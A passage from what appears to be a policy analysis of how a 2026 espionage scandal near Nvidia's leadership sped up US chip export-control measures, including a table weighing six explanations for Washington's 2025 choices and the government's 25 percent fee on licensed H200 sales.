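The suspicion of espionage was the most important thing the public learned in between. It shifted attention from a company's paperwork to a possible Chinese intelligence operation close to the head of Nvidia, which made it harder for politicians of either party to defend him. It also tied the story to a specific person and date, which smuggling through shell companies had lacked. The scandal comes much closer to the definition of a focusing event than any of the seizures in 2025.

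But the scandal could speed up policy only because officials and members of Congress had proposals ready. The Chip Security Act was eighteen months old, the other two bills had been in the defence bill since July, and officials had probably drafted much of the rule. Little happened where no proposal was as far along. The gap that lets Chinese firms buy chips inside the United States was still open in December, although Megaspeed itself may have obtained chips through it.

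Large advances in AI capabilities during 2026 may also have contributed. McGuire notes that the Senate hearing came a day after the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to replace encryption that AI now threatened. Senators might have wanted tighter controls for that reason alone, but the scandal better explains why so much happened in a single month.

The events of 2026 also bear on the six explanations for what Washington did in 2025.

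| Explanation for 2025 | What happened in 2026 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was too weak | Stronger evidence in March and April helped the bills, but H200 sales went ahead | Well for Congress, badly for sales |
| Huang had the president's ear | The government tightened the rules while he was out of his job | Well, though the rule was probably already in draft |
| Advisers wanted to sell | The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule | Unclear; neither had obviously opposed sales |
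| Chip sales were a bargaining chip with Beijing | Licensed sales to China stayed possible | Fairly well |
| The government wanted money | The one route that pays the government a fee stayed open | Fairly well |
| The president can act alone | The rule took effect within days; the bills were still waiting | Well |

Jensen Huang's absence shows little about his influence, because eleven days is too short a test. If he had been the main obstacle to tighter rules, his return might have brought Nvidia some relief. By 5 December it had not, and the company was supporting the new restrictions.

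The desire for revenue explains the administration's policy better in 2026 than it did in 2025. Smugglers and foreign cloud companies pay Washington nothing when they supply Chinese customers, whereas the government takes 25 percent of licensed H200 sales. On the $2.4 billion that Nvidia booked in the quarter to October, that would be about $600 million if the fee applied to the full price. The administration closed the other routes and left licensed sales open, as a government that wanted the money would. But a government that believed in selling older chips under supervision, the policy Sacks had defended all along, would have done the same.
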